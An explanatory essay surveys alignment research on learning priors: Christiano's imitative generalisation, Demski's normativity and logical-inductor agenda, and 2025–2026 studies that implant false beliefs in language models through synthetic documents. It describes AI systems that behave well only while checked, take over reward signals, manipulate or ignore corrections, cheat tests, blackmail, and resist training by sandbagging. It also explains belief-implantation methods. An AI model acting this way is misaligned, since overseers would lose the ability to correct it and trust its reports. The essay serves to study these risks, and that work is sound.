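Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems safe, gives the example of a programming language in which every character has to be written ten times. Suppose the best explanation of some data is a program of 100 characters in an ordinary language. In this language it takes 1,000, so a prior that favours short programs gives it a very low probability. But if a 20-character program could translate from the ordinary language, the translator would take 200 characters and the explanation could follow in the ordinary language, for a total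 of 300. An agent with this prior would therefore learn about the world by first finding a better prior.

Christiano worries that a program with that better prior might also have a goal of its own. The simplest program that predicts well may be one that does so because good predictions serve its goal. It could behave well as long as people can check its predictions, and then stop. Christiano isn't sure how serious the problem is in practice, but thinks the best remedy is to start with the right prior, so that nothing inside the system can improve on it.

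In 2020, Christiano proposed a four-step method for getting such a prior from people. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains that the method aims to make a model answer as a person would after learning from all the data the model has seen.

1. A person or a program writes a set of background assumptions, Z. For an epidemic, Z might say that each patient infects between two and three others.
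2. People judge how plausible Z is. They also predict individual cases while taking Z for granted.
3. A network, f, learns to imitate those predictions, so that it can apply Z to many more cases than people could read.
4. A search looks for the Z with the highest value of

$$\log \text{Prior}(Z)+\sum_{(x,y)}\log f(y\mid x,Z)$$

Here y is what happened in case x, and Prior(Z) is how plausible people judge Z to be. The network then predicts new cases by imitating what people would say if they accepted the selected Z.

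Suppose the data are a record of when a town's buses ran late. Rain delays them, but by chance most of the rain fell on odd-numbered dates. A network trained directly on the record might learn to use the date, if that was easier to pick up than the weather. Christiano's method would compare the two explanations like this (higher is better):

| Background assumption | Plausibility, according to people | Probability of each day's outcome | Score after 20 days | Score after 100 days |
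|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain makes buses late | 0.1 | 0.8 | −6.8 | −24.6 |
| Odd dates make buses late | 0.0001 | 0.9 | −11.3 | −19.7 |

After twenty days, people's sense of what is plausible outweighs the slightly better fit of odd dates. If odd dates kept fitting better for about 59 days, the better fit would outweigh that sense, and by then people might reasonably wonder about the timetable.

Since Z is text, people can read it, object to it and change it. The network's only task is to predict what people would say given Z, so it has no preference about whether Z changes. Human judgement about which assumptions are plausible and what follows from them stays fixed, so if everyone in the town reasoned like Dan, the search would find the assumptions that suited Dan best.

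The method also has to work for assumptions much longer than a sentence. Christiano expects Z might run to trillions of words, so another network would have to store it, and people would examine small parts with help from AI assistants. *Notes on Learning the Prior* says the central issue is how to represent these background models, and *Imitative Generalisation* describes the method as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

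One commenter asked whether Christiano had only moved the problem elsewhere, since the network that imitates people has strange inductive biases too. Christiano replied that these biases matter mostly when a network is used on cases unlike its training examples. Here, people can label a random sample of the cases they want predictions for, so the network never has to generalize to a different kind of case.

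Another commenter pointed out that random samples usually miss rare failures. Suppose a network trains on N answers, then answers 10N questions, and gives a disastrous answer to one question in 10N on average. The chance is about 90% that no disaster appears in training and 63% that at least one appears afterwards. Christiano agreed, and said that rare failures need separate methods. People would at least know what a good answer looks like. A later commenter doubted that a system with an untrustworthy prior could be relied on to find a trustworthy one, because a program seeking to influence the result would try to make the new prior look safe.

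### Correction at every level

Demski's learning normativity agenda aims for a system in which everything can be corrected, including the way it interprets corrections. "Normativity" here means correct behaviour, roughly what people convey with the word "should". Demski's main example is language. Children learn to speak correctly from adults who make mistakes and can't state all the rules, and they can end up speaking better than their teachers.

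*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* presents the agenda partly as a way to recover from human error. People make mistakes when they correct a system, so it should be able to treat a correction as uncertain and reinterpret it later. They also make mistakes when they specify what counts as success, and if they have the system learn what they value instead, they may misspecify how it should learn. So Demski wants the system to learn at all these levels. People can give explicit feedback about only a few of them, so lessons from one level should carry over to the others.

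People should also be able to object to the way a system reached an answer. A Bayesian system can do something like this by ruling out a hypothesis, but it won't apply the objection to similar hypotheses. Suppose it gives a credence of 0.2 to each of three hypotheses that rely on the same dangerous reasoning, and 0.4 to a harmless one. People notice one of the dangerous three and rule it out. The system then scales up the rest, so its credence in each of the other two dangerous ones rises to 0.25, whereas a person would have become more suspicious of them.

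An added supervising level could learn which hypotheses people tend to reject, then lower the credence in the other two by itself. But its own hypotheses about what people reject could be just as dangerous, and no level above it would learn from people's objections. Adding another supervisor would leave the same problem.

Demski therefore wants hypotheses that evaluate one another and themselves. In a comment on *Four Motivations*, a reader suggested that a system could keep a log of its thoughts and have one component read the log and modify the system, occasionally including itself. The reader thought the system might remove its own ability to improve further, but that this problem could be overcome. Demski agreed that no single requirement need take years to meet, but said it was difficult to meet them all together. If hypotheses evaluate one another, an observation that lowers the credence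 in one hypothesis should also affect the credence in those that hypothesis had rated highly, then in those they had rated highly, and so on. Bayes' rule doesn't account for these further effects, and Demski doesn't know how they should work.

Demski's first attempt used quantilizers. A quantilizer starts with a range of actions that are probably safe, ranks them by some measure of value, and picks one at random from the top few per cent. This makes it less likely than an ordinary optimiser to exploit a flaw in the measure. In Demski's design, quantilizers choose the measures, safe ranges and percentages that other quantilizers will use, until another round of choosing would make no difference. People can give feedback on any of these parts. However, a harmful quantilizer at the start could choose harmless-looking successors with hidden faults and disappear from the final mix, so people who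 searched the mix wouldn't find it. The design also permanently fixes what each piece of feedback means, so the system can't later correct a misinterpretation.

Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, questioned the example of language because journalists and novelists follow different norms, and no single standard of correct usage covers both. The review also argues that if one level judges everything, including itself, the result will depend heavily on its initial prior, and two such systems might never agree on what the norms are. This is a serious objection to the hope of leaving nothing fixed, because even if a system can revise every part of itself, the outcome can still depend on where it started.

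Another commenter proposed that the system treat its own source code as a message from its designers, who chose the code because they expected it to work. A robot that finds a 0.9 where 0.09 would make more sense might conclude that somebody had misplaced a decimal point. It could then approve of the repair, like the robot that allows for cosmic rays. Demski liked the idea but thought it was the wrong place to start, because the designers would have to build in a particular theory of how people communicate, and the system could never replace it with a better one.

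### Corrections as bets

Demski later returned to logical inductors, whose credences are market prices. People would correct such a system by adding traders of their own. If they disliked how an existing trader reasoned, they could add a new one that computed the existing trader's trades and made the opposite ones.

Most training gives people less control than this. In reinforcement learning, they can only reward a system's actions. Suppose one hypothesis is that rewards come from doing what people want, and a rival is that they come from anything that sets off the reward signal. Both predict the same rewards until the system gets a chance to take over the signal, so no earlier reward can distinguish them. If people could add traders, they could add one that bets directly against the rival.

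A trader with unlimited money could push a price all the way to $1 by buying every share offered for less, and so act like an ordinary observation. A trader with less money would push the price only part of the way and would lose influence if later prices went against it. Demski suggests treating predictions and evidence as the same kind of thing, so that a person's correction could affect the system's beliefs and still be open to question.

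It is hard to say how much money the people's trader should have. Suppose it has $90 and buys shares in "this plan is dangerous" whenever they cost less than 90 cents. Once traders who disagree have sold it about 100 shares, it has no money left and the price can fall. With unlimited money, it could always keep the price from falling below 90 cents, even when it was wrong about the plan.

The system would also need to know which corrections are legitimate, or it might manipulate people into giving the corrections it prefers. But a system that can dismiss corrections as illegitimate might rewrite itself to ignore them, and if that judgment was wrong, people could no longer correct it. Demski lists how to avoid both outcomes as an open question.

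One commenter thought it risky to correct a system in ways that oppose its learning process. If the process rewards accurate beliefs and people add a false one for safety, the system will keep learning ways around it. The commenter was more comfortable with people settling questions that accuracy leaves open. For example, a system could accurately predict either that it will stand up or that it will stay seated, as long as it then does what it predicted. Wei Dai raised a broader difficulty with using logical induction for philosophical questions. Proofs eventually settle many mathematical claims, but nothing comparable settles philosophical ones, so people who start with different intuitions may never agree.

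### What language models have instead of a prior

A trained language model assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text, and so implicitly to every sequence of words. Its weights therefore resemble a Bayesian prior, which amounts to a giant look-up table, and by construction a prompt conditions that table on the words it contains. But conditioning on the fact that a text contains a claim is different from conditioning on the claim itself. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model treats what it reads in a prompt as a sensible reasoner would treat evidence.

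In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims. Some were plausible news, while others were absurd, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. For each claim, they generated twenty persuasive prompts and used the best. The prompted model applied the claims in related tasks, but it often gave them up when another model argued against them or when it was instructed to reason from first principles. A Bayesian that doubted its source might do the same, though the experiment didn't test whether the model changed its beliefs by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

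Training had a more lasting effect. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning to teach Llama claims such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that assumed it was true, then trained Llama on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. To test whether the cake claim affected related tasks, they asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models usually applied the claims and defended them in debate, except for the most absurd ones.

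In some ways this looked like Bayesian learning. Claims to which the original model assigned lower probability were harder to implant, and its log probabilities for the false answers predicted the success of training fairly well (r² near 0.6 on most measures). Claims usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 training documents, and the least plausible ones needed more.

Other results don't fit a Bayesian prior. A Bayesian gains nothing from reading the same document twice, but many passes over a much smaller set of documents instilled the more plausible claims about as well as one pass over 40,000. A Bayesian would also give more weight to sources it trusted, but attributing the documents to real institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference to how well training instilled the claims. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet could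 identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so no single credence describes both responses.

The timing of training can also matter, whereas a Bayesian reaches the same credences whatever order the evidence comes in. AISI mentions evidence that early training may shape a network's biases irreversibly. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) studies a way around the usual order. The method, which has no equivalent in Bayesian conditioning, takes the change in weights that a model acquires from training on more text and adds it to a version that has already had its later training.

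### Changing how a model learns

Slocum and colleagues mostly tested what a model believed after training. Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing how it would respond to new evidence.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model to accept whatever appeared inside a special tag in its prompt. Each training document came after a tag stating a claim that the document treated as true, and most of these claims were false. They then put new false claims in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, the rate for Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

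This resembles a change of prior more than learning a fact does, because it altered how the model would respond to claims outside its training. In Noor and Yang's terms, it is as if the model's trust in a source had increased. But the new trust was fragile, and the model gave up its claims under pressure more readily than models trained on each claim separately. When Sutradhar and Roger added rewards for not mentioning the tag, the rate rose further, but they warn that the rewards might only have taught the model not to mention its source.

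They also found that, as a side effect, models trained the usual way on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. The model trained to trust the tag kept most of this ability. A Bayesian that learned a false baking temperature would have no reason to change its mind about whether Hogwarts is real.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief changes what a model learns from later training. Models trained on coding problems sometimes learn to cheat, for example by ending the program before the tests run. Learning to cheat can also make them misbehave in unrelated situations. We can think of the training as evidence about what kind of character the model should play. Suppose the probability that the character is bad starts at 0.1, and that a bad character cheats 90% of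 the time and a good one 10% of the time. After one instance of cheating, the probability that the character is bad rises to 0.5. If cheating were acceptable, so that good characters cheated as often as bad ones, the probability would stay at 0.1.

Earlier work had found that telling a model in its training prompts that the cheating is acceptable prevents the wider misbehaviour, and Jose and Stastny confirmed this with Llama 3.3 70B. They then tested whether a belief the model already held could give the same protection. Before teaching it to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as helpful because it shows developers the weaknesses in their tests. The model seemed to accept this, since it spoke well of cheating, held to this view in debates and approved of its own cheating when shown examples.

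But after the model trained on the documents learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that weren't trained on them. On a combined misbehaviour score, which included blackmail and framing a colleague, its four training runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without the documents ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misbehaviour that they were meant to break.

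Documents could still steer later learning when they didn't have to overcome an existing association. In another experiment, documents linked cheating with particular ethical views, and models that learned to cheat then adopted those views. So a model's stated beliefs, even when they are consistent and hold up under pressure, are a poor guide to how it will learn. Designers who want to correct the equivalent of a prior would need to test what the model learns next.

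The analogy with a Bayesian agent also fails on endorsement, because training changes a network's weights whether or not the network would approve. The network makes no calculation about its designers like the robot's. But Jose and Stastny note that more capable models may resist training, by protecting their goals or deliberately performing badly. For such a model, it would matter, as it does for the robot, whether it regarded its designers' changes as information or as noise.

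### When should one learner trust another?

Demski now treats the problem as one of trust between two learning processes. In an outline for researchers who want to join the project, Demski explains that experience alone is a weak basis for trusting an intelligent agent, because such an agent can break a pattern that had always held before, often on purpose. The work starts with the simpler case of an agent trusting itself, which is also the subject of the tiling theorems.

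In another outline, Demski says that perfecting decision theory has become a lower priority than modelling something closer to what happens at leading AI companies. The new model has two logical inductors, one representing human progress in science and philosophy and the other representing the progress of AI. Demski asks when one should trust the other.

A logical inductor learns to trust its own later prices. By analogy, the people's inductor might trust the AI's if, for a claim φ and any probability p,

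$$E_{\text{people}}\big(\phi \mid P_{\text{AI}}(\phi)>p\big)\;\gtrsim\;p$$

An agent could learn to correct its prior on questions that eventually have answers. Suppose people trade shares in a set of claims, and each share pays $1 if its claim is true. The people price the shares at 50 cents, an AI prices them at 80, and about 80% of the claims turn out to be true. A trader in the people's market that copied the AI would make 30 cents a share on average, and as it grew richer, its trades would pull the people's prices towards the AI's.

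The trader can't earn trust on questions that nobody can settle, because its shares in them never pay out. An AI that was honest about everything people could check and misleading about the rest would have the same record as one that was honest throughout. How far the people's inductor would extend its trust from the questions people can check to the rest depends on the traders it started with.

To accept correction, the AI has to trust people. Its inductor would have to give weight to people's prices even after its own had become more accurate on most questions. Like the robot with a credence of 0.97, it would see little to gain from people who are right less often than it expects to be. It would need to have learned that people can still be right on some questions where it is confident, which it can learn from experience only if some of those questions get settled.
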